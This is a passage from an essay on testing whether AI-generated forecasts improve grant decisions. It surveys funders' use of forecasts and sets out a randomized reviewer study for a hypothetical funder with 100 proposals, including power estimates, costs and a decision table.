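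This is a good example of a funder stating in advance what would count as influence. But GiveWell can check the prediction properly only if staff recorded what they planned to fund before they saw the forecasts. In a separate account, GiveWell (2025) also drew on 11 outside experts and its own staff. It gave no single number much weight and concluded that large cuts were plausible and hard to predict.

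Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports that its grantmakers often assign probabilities to the possible results of their grants. Comparing these predictions with the actual results could show whether the grantmakers are calibrated. Coefficient Giving closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

The company FutureSearch sells a tool that comes closer to what a grantmaker needs. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by one of its employees, describes AI forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals that were open at the end of July 2026. For each proposal, the tool estimated the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly action based on the work. It made separate estimates for no grant, a partial grant and full funding. For a journalism project asking for $171,000, the estimates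 were 78%, 79% and 81%.

The right quantity to estimate is the difference in a project's chance of success between full funding and no grant, because a project that will succeed anyway doesn't need the money. But each project is either funded or not, so its result can't confirm a difference of three percentage points. A researcher would need about 2,800 similar projects with a grant and 2,800 without to check a difference that small. The forecasts also don't show whether donors who use them make better funding decisions.

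*Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (2025) is a registered plan for a related trial, which would randomly assign reviewers to proposals to test whether expertise in a proposal's subject makes reviews better at predicting results. *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* reports that the Indian government sent AI monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 2025, and that its partners randomized part of the program in the state of Odisha. This suggests that a foundation could randomize forecasts for 100 proposals.

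### A study for a mid-sized funder

A hypothetical funder has 100 eligible proposals and $4 million for AI-related work, enough for 40 grants of $100,000. It wants to know whether using a detailed AI forecasting model leads to different and better grants than using a simple trend.

It can't assign the model to some proposals and not others if the same staff review them all, because a reviewer who has read the model can't forget it when the next proposal arrives. The funder should therefore randomize reviewers. The study would run as follows:

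1. Staff define a good grant as one that judges would fund again at the same price, knowing what it had produced after 18 months. They also define "soon" as a specific AI milestone by a specific date, and estimate each proposal's value if AI comes soon and if it comes late.
2. Staff sort the proposals into ten batches of ten, each with a mix of quick and slow projects. The funder recruits 40 outside reviewers and randomly assigns 20 to the model and 20 to the trend. Two reviewers from each group read each batch, without discussing it.
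3. Each reviewer writes down the chance that AI will come soon and picks four proposals to fund.
4. Each reviewer then reads a brief. Both versions have the same length, the same recent data and the same trend extrapolation. One adds the model's probabilities and main inputs, and the other adds more background on the data.
5. Reviewers restate their probability and make their final four picks.
6. The funder assigns five batches at random to each group, draws one of that group's two reviewers for each batch, and funds that reviewer's final picks. Staff may veto a grant only for legal or safety reasons, and they record every veto.
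7. After 18 months, three judges who don't know which group chose a grant decide by majority whether it was good.

The main measure is how many of their first four picks reviewers replace. Reconsidering alone will lead to some changes, so the control group also reads a brief and picks again. Reviewers must pick exactly four because otherwise the model could look influential just by making them approve more grants, as the naval decision aid led officers to recommend higher alerts.

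Suppose reviewers with the trend replace an average of 0.4 picks, with a standard deviation of 0.7. With 20 reviewers in each group, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 1.0 in the other group. If the two groups replaced the same number on average, the funder could rule out an effect of more than about 0.4 picks per reviewer.

The funder should also check that reviewers who raised their probability of "soon" replaced slow projects with quick ones, and that those who lowered it did the opposite.

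After making their real choices, all reviewers complete a practice round with invented proposals and a known arrival date for advanced AI. If they ignore the date even when it is certain, the problem is how they use forecasts, and a more accurate model wouldn't help. The funder also scores the model and the trend on 20 questions that will be resolved within a year, though so few questions can reveal only a large difference in accuracy.

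The study would cost $120,000, or 3% of the grant budget. This covers $2,000 per reviewer, $10,000 for the judges and $30,000 for the briefs and administration. The funder should publish its plan, and commit to how it will respond to the results, before the first reviewer starts.

| Result | What the funder does next |
|---|---|
| Reviewers with the model replace no more picks than the others | Use the simple trend in grant reviews |
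| They replace more, but in no consistent direction | Rewrite the brief and test it again |
| They replace more in the expected direction, but the model scores worse than the trend | Stop using the model, because it is moving money on poor forecasts |
| They replace more in the expected direction, and the model scores better | Join other funders in a larger trial of results |

Reviewers can choose only among the proposals in front of them, so the study would miss any value the model has in suggesting new programs. The study is also too small to settle whether the model leads to better grants. With 20 grants in each group, it would probably detect an improvement only if the model raised the share of good grants from 50% to almost 90%. Twenty funders running the same study would together have 400 grants per group, enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% if the judges made no mistakes. If the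 judges' majority was right 87% of the time, detecting that rise would take 37 funders.
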